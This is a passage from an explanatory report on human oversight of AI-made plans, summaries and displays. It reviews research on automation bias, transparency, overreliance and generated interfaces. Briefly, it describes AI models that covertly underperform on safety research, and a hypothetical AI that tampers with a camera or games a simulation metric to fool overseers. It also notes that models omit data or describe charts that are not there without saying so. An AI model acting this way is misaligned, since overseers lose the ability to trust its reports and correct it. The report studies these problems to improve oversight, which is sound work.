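The first row shows how often the readers changed their minds by chance, so condensing probably caused most of the changes in the second row. The summaries of the filings tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts needed to interpret them. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgement, 37% of the judgements changed back. Adding the same number of other facts reversed 16 to 19%.

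The instruction in the third row may be an easy improvement. It asked the model to keep any comparison, caveat or offsetting fact a reader would need to understand each point, with no increase in length. This worked better than the general request for accuracy did in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, perhaps because it specified what to keep. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

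The readers in this experiment were small AI models that could not ask questions, so the results don't show how often a summary would change a minister's mind. The judgement based on the full text also wasn't necessarily right. But an office could usefully run a similar test by giving some staff a full analysis and others the AI's summary of it, then checking whether both groups would approve the same plans.

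### Checking a summary against its sources

An official can check a suspicious statement in a summary against the source. An omission is harder to catch because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Their method tests for omissions by changing a fact in the source and measuring how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. For the example plan, it would replace "loses 100 million" in the analysis with "loses 30 million". The probability should fall if the summary mentions the loss of 100 million, because the summary no longer fits the source, but should hardly change if the summary leaves the loss out.

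This method only checks a fact that someone has already chosen. *OmitEHR* (2026) looks for the important facts itself, in hospital records. It learns from clinicians' summaries which kinds of sentence they tend to include, then lists the high-ranking sentences that are missing from the AI's summary. An agency could try the same with its archive of briefings, but if past writers rarely mentioned unlikely losses, the tool might not flag them either.

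A third approach is to help people search the sources for themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a display that puts an AI's summary beside its source documents. Software splits each sentence of the summary into separate claims, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and highlights the relevant passages. The documents appear as cards on a canvas. One layout arranges the cards by how relevant they are to the summary and which part of it they relate to, while another groups documents on similar subjects. The design is close to what Woods and colleagues recommended, because it organises all the documents before the user selects any.

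Eighteen people recruited at a university each used both layouts and an ordinary list, with a different set of 60 documents each time. All three versions had the same labels and highlights.

| Result | List | Ordered by summary | Grouped by subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers (out of 10) | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Time | 12.3 min | 8.2 min | 10.7 min |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 5.64 | 6.31 | 6.24 |

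Both layouts helped a great deal overall, but more than half of the improvement came from two questions. These asked what topics the documents covered and how many documents discussed a given topic. Each set of documents mixed two very different subjects, such as crime and sport, which probably made the groups easy to see. The layouts made little difference when people had to find a claim that the sources contradicted, and no clear difference when they had to find a claim without evidence.

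A display like this could show an official that a summary ignores a whole subject. In one demonstration, the summary concentrated on business news and left out a group of 26 science articles. The display would be less likely to reveal that a summary omits a single paragraph about a rare loss, because one paragraph does not form a visible group.

People could also answer the questions about contradicted and unsupported claims by reading the software's labels, so their scores don't show whether they would have noticed a wrong label. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lead them to miss one. When people had to choose the documents behind a label, the layout ordered by summary made them more confident but no more accurate. Before relying on such a tool, an office could put a few false labels into a test summary and count how many its staff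 catch.

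## Human-factors research on whether overseers catch errors

An official can understand a plan exactly as an AI presents it and still not notice that it is wrong. Suppose the plan for the payment system has clerks load the old records in weeks 16–17. An official who can explain why the loading has to wait for the audit would do well on a comprehension test. But the plan will fail if the new system can't read the old records' format, and she could not learn that from the briefing. She would have to check the plan against something outside it, such as a sample of the records or the memory of a clerk who worked through the last changeover.

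Human-factors researchers have studied for decades whether pilots, plant operators and people who supervise robots catch errors. They set tasks with known answers, so they can count how many errors people catch. But the tasks take much less time than approving a policy, and most of the participants are students, so the results are a better guide to how people treat a machine's advice than to how many errors a minister would catch.

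### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, set out these three levels in 1995. DST Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, illustrates them with a pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, works out what their position implies about their aims, and judges how likely they are to attack. In the payment project, an official would perceive that the supplier is two weeks late, understand that this delays the pilot phase, and anticipate that the switch-over will slip to week 23.

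Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulated task at random moments and asking people what is going on. According to *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a short guide to the method, freezing avoids the problems of asking afterwards, when people have forgotten details or reconstruct what they must have known. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which covers 14 earlier reviews, found 38 measurement tools and little evidence that most of them work well. The freezing method had the most supporting evidence, though it can be awkward to use.

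An office could borrow a method from flight-simulator research by stopping a presentation halfway, blanking the screen and asking the official what is late, what the delay affects and when the project will finish. Her answers would show only whether she had followed the presentation. In a simulator, the researcher knows where the aircraft really are, so a pilot who trusts a faulty instrument gets the question wrong. But nobody yet knows how a plan will turn out, so an official who believes a faulty plan gives the expected answers. The office would therefore have to plant errors in the presentation to test whether she can catch them.

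### What people lose when they only monitor

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an automated expert system, which then failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers thought awareness most likely fell because people had gone from working on the task to passively taking in the system's results. The amount of control people kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

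An official who receives an AI's finished analysis has a passive role from the start. Unlike an analyst who had spent a month doing the work by hand, the official has no memory of which figures were hard to find or which assumptions were guesses.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They treated a system as more automated if it did more of the work at any stage, or if it went further along a sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They calculated rank correlations, where +1 means a measure always rose with automation and −1 means it always fell.

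| Measure | Average correlation with automation | Experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among experiments that included this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Recommendations, which most written briefings include, therefore call for care. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, so an official could ask for the analysis first, write down what she would do, and then read what the AI recommends.

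Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex industrial work, doubt that experiments like these can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. The automation in these experiments also broke down completely, and people then had to do the task themselves, but a wrong analysis looks much like a right one, so the official may never learn that she should take over. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm, but they had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

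### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

If people lose track because they can't see a machine's work, an obvious remedy is to show it. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of displays that do this, based on Endsley's three levels. Researchers call a display more transparent if it covers more of these levels.

| Level | What the display shows | Example from the payment system |
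| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The machine's goal and plan | Switch over in week 21 |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it considered | The loading waits for the audit because the old records include closed accounts |
| 3 | What it expects to happen and how uncertain that is | Week 21 depends on the supplier, whose dates are uncertain |

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model on people who sent robotic vehicles on missions. A software agent recommended one plan and offered a second, and its recommendation was wrong on three of the eight missions. The fullest display combined text, a chart and vehicle icons, and made uncertain elements see-through. With this display, people were best at both following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload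 was no heavier and their responses no slower. In a later replication, people again performed best with the fullest display but took longer to respond.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Each of 131 students made 200 choices between two vehicles, with 25 seconds for each. The machine's advice was right 75% of the time. The more transparent display added graphs of how the machine had calculated each vehicle's scores, with a symbol for each factor used, such as rain. With this display, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the machine more, but they did not reject wrong advice more often.

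This happened even though students could have caught the mistake by comparing the display's map and graph. When the machine overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the graph.

The source of the errors may explain why the two experiments disagree. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent erred because it did not consider outside information, such as the commander's intentions, which participants received in separate messages. A display of the agent's reasons could help them notice the omission. In the later experiment, the machine made calculation errors, and participants had to check the calculation item by item to find them. Similarly, a list of an AI's assumptions could help an official a lot if the AI had overlooked a clerks' strike that she knew was coming, but it would help much less if the AI had added up the costs wrongly.

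Half the students in the 2024 experiment were also told whether the machine was "highly confident" (90%) or "somewhat confident" (60%). When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, so their overall accuracy was no better than that of students who weren't told. The label changed how suspicious they were in general but did not help them tell which advice was wrong.

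More detail can cancel the benefit of an explanation. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which an agent suggested changes to a convoy's route. Giving a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", made people less complacent and improved their choices. Also stating how old the report was ("1 hour") removed the improvement, perhaps because people did not know how to interpret it. In a second experiment, where people could see information about both routes, reasons did not help overall and seemed to hurt those who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

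Reviews of this research, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues, have found that transparency can improve how accurately people use automation without adding to their workload. In his dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe tested transparency in automated collision avoidance and found that it affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. But overall accuracy can rise simply because people accept more correct advice. The 2024 experiment cites one by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which a more transparent display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

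Results from recent experiments are mixed. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much of the machine's reasoning to see. People asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but this choice did not improve their accuracy. In these studies the fuller display made people faster but no more accurate, although the group's pooled results from all its experiments show a gain in accuracy. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people followed a ship-navigation aid more and performed better when they were told beforehand which facts it used.

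In a related experiment, people could pay to check the machine's advice with a calculator. They checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice when more was at stake. When the display was more transparent, they checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They may have treated seeing the machine's reasoning as a substitute for checking it.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

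Experiments with AI advice have also found that people often agree with an AI when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance, and that explanations frequently fail to reduce it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that overreliance is partly a sensible choice, because people save effort by trusting the AI when checking an answer takes as much effort as finding it.

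In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. An explanation as hard to follow as the original problem gives people little reason to read it. Larger payments for correct answers also affected how much people relied on the AI.

A maze is an ideal case, because anyone can see whether a path runs through a wall. Some errors in a plan are just as easy to see when drawn. In the payment project, the supplier builds the system in weeks 10–15 and installs terminals in weeks 10–11. A chart with one row for each team would show the two jobs overlapping, and the official could ask whether the supplier has enough engineers for both. In prose, the two sets of dates would be several sentences apart. Other problems, such as an insolvent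 supplier, would be hard to spot in any chart.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared visual and written explanations by giving 85 healthcare practitioners an AI's advice on chest X-rays with a written explanation, a map highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, or both. The written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding the map reduced it. A plausible reason is that fluent medical reasoning is convincing by itself, and the map showed practitioners where to look on the X-ray to check the AI's claim.

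This favours pictures only for people who can judge the underlying evidence. An official who sees a highlighted paragraph from an engineering report may find it no easier to assess than the AI's summary. She can more easily use a check that needs no engineering knowledge, such as phoning the last agency that used the supplier.

People also invent quick checks that don't work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as signs that an AI's answer was accurate. Experienced programmers who supervised AI agents sometimes assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

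### What missed errors and false alarms cost

A display that helps people catch more errors may not be the better choice if it also makes them reject more sound work. Suppose an agency receives 100 AI analyses, of which 10 are wrong. With display A, its officials catch 60% of the errors but reject 5% of the sound analyses. With display B, they catch 40% and reject 2%.

| Result | Display A | Display B | Approving everything |
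| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong analyses caught | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong analyses approved | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound analyses rejected | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 90 |

Display B lets through 50% more errors than display A, but it would look better in a study that reported only overall accuracy, because it produces slightly more correct decisions. Display A prevents two more bad approvals but leads to 2.7 more wrongly rejected analyses, so it is better if a bad approval does more than 1.35 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection (2.7 ÷ 2).

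If approving a wrong analysis costs 30 million and rejecting a sound one forgoes a gain of 8 million, mistakes cost 156 million with display A (4 × 30 + 4.5 × 8) and 194 million with display B. If the AI improves until only one analysis in 100 is wrong, mistakes cost less with display B.

| Cost of mistakes, in millions | Display A | Display B | Approving everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 wrong, rejection is final | 156 | 194 | 300 |
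| 1 wrong, rejection is final | 52 | 34 | 30 |
| 1 wrong, rejection leads to a second look costing 0.1 million | 13 | 18 | 30 |

In the middle row, the agency would do best to approve everything, because its officials reject so many sound analyses that their checking does more harm than good. The last row assumes that a second analyst examines every rejected analysis and always judges it correctly. False alarms then do very little harm, and display A is the best choice again. An agency that wants its officials to raise doubts should therefore limit the harm that mistaken doubts can do.

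The calculation assumes that officials catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are, but they probably catch a smaller share when the AI is usually right. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), described in the 2024 study, a more transparent display helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the machine was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable.

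### When one AI makes both the plan and the simulation

An official who doubts an AI's plan for making payments may ask the AI to simulate it. If the AI assumed in the plan that the old records are readable, it will probably assume the same in the simulation, which will then show the payments going out on time. This reassuring result is not an independent check, because the same AI produced both the plan and the simulation.

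Suppose one plan in ten has a serious fault. A separate team working from the agency's own records builds a simulation that would reveal 80% of such faults. The AI that wrote the plan builds one that would reveal 10%. Neither ever raises a false alarm. If the separate team's simulation runs smoothly, the chance that the plan is faulty falls from 10% to about 2%. If the AI's own simulation runs smoothly, it falls only to 9%, yet the official would see much the same thing on her screen in both cases. (As with SimCity, trying more settings would not help if the fault is in a part of the model that she can't adjust.)

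*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes a harder version of the problem, using an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the security camera would show after any series of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to the people in charge. The search might find actions that keep the diamond safe, or actions that tamper with the camera so that the video shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. People who judge only by the predicted video can't tell the difference.

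To predict the video correctly, the AI may have had to work out that something would interfere with the camera. It would then have the information people need. The obvious way to get it is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but people can mark its answers only when they know the truth. In those cases, an AI that reports the truth would get full marks, and so would one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video has fooled people, which is when people need the truth.

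The payment simulation can have the same problem as the camera. If it counts a payment as "made" when the system sends it, the AI can raise the share of payments made with a plan that sends money to closed accounts faster. The official sees that 99% of payments were made in the first week, even though some recipients have received nothing. She could catch this by asking for evidence from outside the simulation, such as a trial in one office where staff telephone 50 recipients to ask whether the money arrived.

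The vault is a thought experiment about the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues did not claim that AI systems of the time behaved this way. But there is some reason not to rely on an AI's candour. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. A simulation by a different company's model gives more protection than one by the same model, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Records, site visits and small trials avoid this problem because they don't depend on any model.

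### What effective oversight requires

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people can take over when the AI fails, detect and override its errors, or rely on it so selectively that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

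Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight often has to work at several levels of an organisation. For the payment system, an official would question the plan before approving it, an analyst would compare the AI's past forecasts with what happened, and an auditor would check that both had done their part. The analyst could discover that the AI's schedules are usually three weeks too short, which the official could not learn from a single plan.

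*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for human oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (she is not exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. An official who receives a plan after a minister has announced it may meet the last three conditions, but she no longer has the power to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because they make a person responsible for harm she cannot prevent.

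Faas and colleagues also asked specialists in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded students' answers. The overseers had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses and concentrating on borderline cases. These were small workshops that recorded people's experiences, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors. An official with half an hour for a 400-page analysis can't check everything either, and knowing where the AI has gone wrong before may help her.

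Mitchell and colleagues think that present AI agents make these conditions harder to meet. Agents produce long records of their reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and they ask for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve. Their accounts of their own work can also be misleading. Their supervisors also get less practice at the underlying task. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in when needed as machines do more of the work.

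Mitchell and colleagues also see a risk that poor oversight will reinforce itself. Developers use people's feedback to train AI models, so if tired overseers approve bad work, later models may learn to produce more of it.

Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and others who work with AI all day. A minister who considers one large plan a month is less likely to suffer from approval fatigue. Loss of skill is a greater risk for her, because she depends on analysts who can tell when an AI's figures look wrong, and new analysts may never learn to do so if AI writes every analysis. The paper recommends deliberate pauses at important decisions, training to recognise fatigue, rotation of staff and practices that preserve expertise. For example, an agency could have its analysts work through a few plans each year before they see the AI's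 version, which would also give it an independent analysis to compare with the AI's.

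## Trials of presentations made by AI

People designed most of the displays in the experiments described so far, but an AI model can now produce a generated interface, which is an interactive page or tool made in response to a single request. Most trials of these interfaces have asked people only which version they prefer. The few that tested understanding used a textbook chapter, charts of a nursing exercise and factory data, so they are only a rough guide to how well an official would understand a plan.

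### How a model builds an interactive page

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, describe a system that builds a page in four steps. If an official asked it how a late supplier would affect the payment system, it might proceed like this:

1. A model writes a specification of the page's purpose and features, such as a slider for the delay and a chart of the twelve tasks.
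2. It plans which views the page will have and how the user will move between them. For each component, it lists the possible states and the actions that change them. A button marked "bad case", for example, has two states (loss hidden and loss shown), and a click switches between them.
3. It writes the code, using ready-made parts such as charts, maps and calculators.
4. A model writes scoring criteria for this particular request and scores several versions of the page out of 100. The system then rewrites the best version, and repeats this until a page scores at least 90 or it has done five rounds.

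The second step can frame the analysis before any code is written. If the button starts in the state that hides the loss, an official who never clicks it will not see the loss.

The fourth step improves only what the criteria measure. For a request about quantum physics, the criteria included visual structure, clarity and how well the page explained the concept. A page could do well on all three and still give the wrong switch-over date. An agency could add a test with a known answer, such as checking that a two-week delay to task 4 moves the switch-over to week 23.

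Google's system, described by Leviathan and colleagues, gives a model detailed instructions, examples, and tools for searching the web and making images. The model writes a complete page, and other software then repairs common faults. Producing a page can take a minute or two. Better models have made the method much more dependable. On one set of requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced errors 29% of the time and Gemini 3 never did. But a page that runs without errors can still contain false information, and Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge occasional inaccuracies in Google's announcement of the system.

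Jiang and colleagues' Graphologue was already turning a model's long answers into diagrams in 2023. Chen and colleagues point out that its designers had fixed the interface in advance, whereas the newer systems write one for each request.

### What people preferred

Chen and colleagues used 100 requests written by Claude 3.7 on ten topics. Three paid online judges compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided. In a second study, 76 people judged answers to their own requests. Leviathan and colleagues took about 100 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had two people rate each pair of answers.

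| Generated interface compared with | Preferred the generated interface | Preferred the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat with Claude 3.7 (Chen and colleagues) | 84% | 12% |
| Chat with GPT-4o (Chen and colleagues) | 69% | 30% |
| Chat, on people's own requests (Chen and colleagues) | 51% | 41% |
| Formatted text from a model (Leviathan and colleagues) | 83% | 14% |
| Page made by a human expert (Leviathan and colleagues) | 35% | 50% |

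Neither group tested whether people understood the answers.

The first row probably exaggerates the advantage of generated interfaces, because Chen and colleagues removed the pages and graphics that Claude added to 26% of its replies. The third row is more realistic and shows a lead of only 10 percentage points. People who ask a real question know what they want from the answer, and many everyday questions do not need an interactive page. But judges favoured generated interfaces most strongly for data analysis (94%) and business strategy (88%), the topics closest to an agency's work.

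Appearance can have a large effect on such ratings. In Leviathan and colleagues' comparisons, people preferred a model's formatted text to its plain text by 81% to 1%, although headings and bold type add no facts. In Chen and colleagues' study, 86.5% of the judges who commented on credibility or professionalism preferred the generated interface, though many said both answers were reasonable. An official might likewise trust a plan more because it comes as a polished tool.

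*Auto-Slides* (2025) also relied on ratings. Twenty-four researchers rated AI-made slides above a chatbot's summaries for clarity and for how well they supported understanding, but the ratings don't show which group understood more.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) measured effort by comparing generated interfaces with text versions containing the same information. People needed an average of 3.4 exchanges with the AI to finish a task in text and 1.2 with the interface, presumably because they could fill in several fields at once. The comparison covered only tasks for which the interface had worked in all three sessions, which favours the interface. Fewer exchanges save officials time but also give them fewer chances to question the AI.

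### Trials that tested understanding

In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team tested a system that rewrites a textbook chapter to suit the reader's school grade and interests, then makes slides, an audio lesson, a mind map and quizzes. Sixty students aged 15 to 18 studied a chapter on the adolescent brain, either with this system or in an ordinary digital reader. Those who used the system scored higher on both an immediate test and a later one.

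This is better evidence than a preference, but it doesn't show which part of the system helped. Answering practice questions improves memory, so the quizzes might have produced the gain without the slides or the mind map. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025), a separate report on the experiment, says that students preferred the AI version and discloses that Google funded the study and helped design and analyse it. A smaller study of 24 participants, *GenAIReading* (2025), found that adding AI-made images and summaries to a text raised test scores by 7.5%.

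In *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students' Comprehension*, Yan, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) tested AI as a guide to charts that people had made. They randomly assigned 117 students with healthcare backgrounds to one of three kinds of help with a bar chart, a network and a map of a nursing exercise. One group saw annotated charts, another could ask a chatbot questions, and the third had a chatbot that also asked them questions, such as what a line's thickness meant, and commented on their answers. Everyone answered six questions before getting help, six after using it, and six after working on new data without it.

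| Type of help | Median score before | With help | After losing the help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotated charts | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Chatbot that answers questions | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chatbot that also asks questions | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The groups differed significantly only in the last column, where the group whose chatbot asked questions did best. Every group improved, but none worked without help throughout, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Educators and researchers wrote the guiding questions, whereas an AI that has misunderstood a plan might ask the wrong ones. Still, the method would be easy to add to a briefing. Before an official approves the example plan, the AI could ask her what happens in the tenth case.

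*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) recruited the participants most like decision-makers, 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries, online. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and others used a conventional dashboard, a screen of charts with filters, to examine the same invented factory data. The managers did three increasingly difficult tasks, starting with finding the day of lowest consumption.

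| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

The overall difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the chatbot's advantage shrank significantly between the easiest task and the hardest. Managers also found the chatbot less demanding to use, though this difference narrowed as the tasks got harder. Figliè and colleagues suggest that hard tasks require people to compare many facts, which are visible together on a dashboard but spread over several messages in a conversation. The managers always did the hardest task last, so practice with the dashboard may also have helped narrow the gap.

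A current model would probably answer more accurately than GPT-4o, but its user would still have to compare facts across messages. The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. For a complicated plan, an official might do best to question a chatbot while keeping a chart of the whole plan on screen. The trial did not test that combination, and neither of its formats was a simulation or a written briefing.

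### Novices who make charts with a chatbot

An official may also ask a chatbot for a chart instead of going to an analyst. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people, mostly students, with no training or professional experience in making charts. Each used ChatGPT for three tasks with data on films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best. They had no time limit and then wrote down three to five findings per task.

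ChatGPT made 178 charts in the 60 sessions. The researchers judged 22 of them unusable and 20 barely usable. They found an average of 1.9 design flaws per chart, most often missing units. ChatGPT did not warn users about any of those 42 charts. In 30 cases it suggested an improvement, but presented it as optional.

Participants wrote down 11 false findings, which is at most about 6% of the total if everyone wrote at least three per task. All 11 came from participants misreading the charts, not from ChatGPT's text, and ten involved charts that the researchers had marked as cluttered, poorly designed or hard to use.

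Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5 and their confidence at 3.7. Eight of the 20 expressed some doubt about ChatGPT's output, but the researchers counted only three attempts to check the data in all 60 sessions. When people noticed a problem, they often couldn't fix it. One participant said a single small adjustment had "completely wrecked the entire chart," and 11 of 16 attempts to make a cluttered chart clearer failed.

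Giving ChatGPT more precise instructions did not reliably help. All the unusable charts came from the 37 sessions in which participants specified the design or questioned the output, partly because ChatGPT carried out unworkable requests. In the other 23 sessions, participants left the decisions to ChatGPT, which made more inconsistent choices about how to analyse the data.

Lee and colleagues also gave the opening request from each session to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither made an unusable chart, and both made fewer design errors than ChatGPT. Claude, however, often left out data without noting the omission. Newer models may make even better charts, but a well-drawn chart can still hide a choice that changes the conclusion.

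### When the average rises and the total falls

Two of the participants asked about trends in film budgets and revenue. Their line charts looked almost identical in design but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged the figures for each year's films in one session and added them up in the other. This can happen even when every number in both charts is correct, as an invented example from a public agency shows.

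| Year | Large projects (8 million each) | Small projects (2 million each) | Total spending | Average per project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 48 million | 4 million |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 40 million | 5 million |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 36 million | 6 million |

The total falls by 25% even though the average rises by 50%, because the number of projects halves, from 12 to 6 (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The median, or middle value, rises even more, from 2 million to 8 million.

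An official who asks for "the trend in project costs" could get any of these. The average has risen because the agency has stopped doing most of its small projects, though no project has become more expensive. If she sees the average, she may conclude that contractors are charging more and order an inquiry.

Lee and colleagues propose that an AI disclose such choices beside the chart or statement they affect. It would say how it combined the data, what it left out and which scale it used. It would also say whether a statement comes directly from the displayed values, a judgement about how the chart looks, or knowledge outside the data. They warn that a full list could overwhelm a novice, so the most important choices should be visible and the rest available on request.

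For the agency's chart, a good note would be "Average cost per project. Total spending fell from 48 to 36 million because the agency did fewer small projects." A note that said only "Values are means" would disclose the choice but not show the official that it matters. To write the better note, the AI has to try other measures, which takes very little time. An office could instruct it to calculate the total, the average and the median whenever it draws a trend, and to say so if some rise while others fall. Lee and colleagues did not test their proposal, so it is not known whether novices would read such notes.

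### Whether AI can check its own displays

A model could check an image of its finished page before anyone else sees it, which might catch faults that are hard to find in the code, such as overlapping labels. But in some of Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude described charts that had failed to appear. It told the user about "the strong downward slope you see" beside an empty chart.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, including 28 about simple charts. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and these models' chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each averaged only 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than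 with text.

Small error rates matter when a presentation has many charts. If a model checks each chart correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has a 54% chance of checking 20 charts without a mistake (0.97²⁰). The model might do better on ordinary charts, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly.

Models have done much worse on pictures that require a careful search. One task in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) was to count the separate connected groups in an image. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 problems (11%), while three people averaged 96%. Models released since then may do better. A model with this weakness could easily overlook a missing link in a picture of the payment project's network, although it could find the same gap in a written list of which task depends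 on which.

*Does visualization help AI understand data?* (Li, Sun and Wattenberg, 2025) found that two models described data more accurately when they had a scatterplot as well as the raw numbers. It is probably most sensible to have the model look for visible faults in a chart while ordinary software recalculates every displayed number from the source data. The software would not detect that a chart showed an average where a total was needed, so a person still has to check that the chart answers the right question.

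### Explaining a simulation in text

AI can also work in the opposite direction, by running a simulation and explaining the results in text. The official then doesn't have to decide which settings to try, and different readers can get different explanations. For the payment system, the AI might write:

| Reader | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Minister | "If the supplier is two weeks late, the switch-over moves from week 21 to week 23." |
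| Finance director | "One run in ten loses 100 million, so the average result is a gain of 8 million." |
| Head of training | "Your course can finish two weeks late without delaying the switch-over, unless the training also takes longer than planned." |

All three are correct, but the minister, who has to approve the plan, hasn't learned about the loss. An office should therefore list the facts that every version must contain, and have the AI write each version from the simulation's results, not from another version. In Google's textbook system, the AI makes the slides, the audio lesson and the mind map from the rewritten text, so a mistake in the rewriting could appear in all of them.

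An AI that can read the simulation's code could also write a text explanation that lists the assumptions that have no slider, such as the supplier having enough engineers.

The explanation may not match the simulation, since AI summaries often leave out limits and caveats. An analyst can check whether it does by changing the simulation and asking for a new explanation. If she raises the chance of the bad case from 10% to 20%, the new explanation for the finance director should give an average loss of 4 million. If it still shows a gain, the AI is not describing the current results.

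## Tests, surveys and workshops with officials and other leaders

Few participants in the experiments described so far had authority over a plan. A minister might read a chart better than a student because she sees more charts, or worse because she has less time. Some researchers have tested officials and other leaders, mostly on climate change. Their studies used graphs, icons and forecasts but did not compare a simulation with a written briefing, so the results are mainly useful for judging whether findings from the public apply to people in government.

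### Two climate graphs

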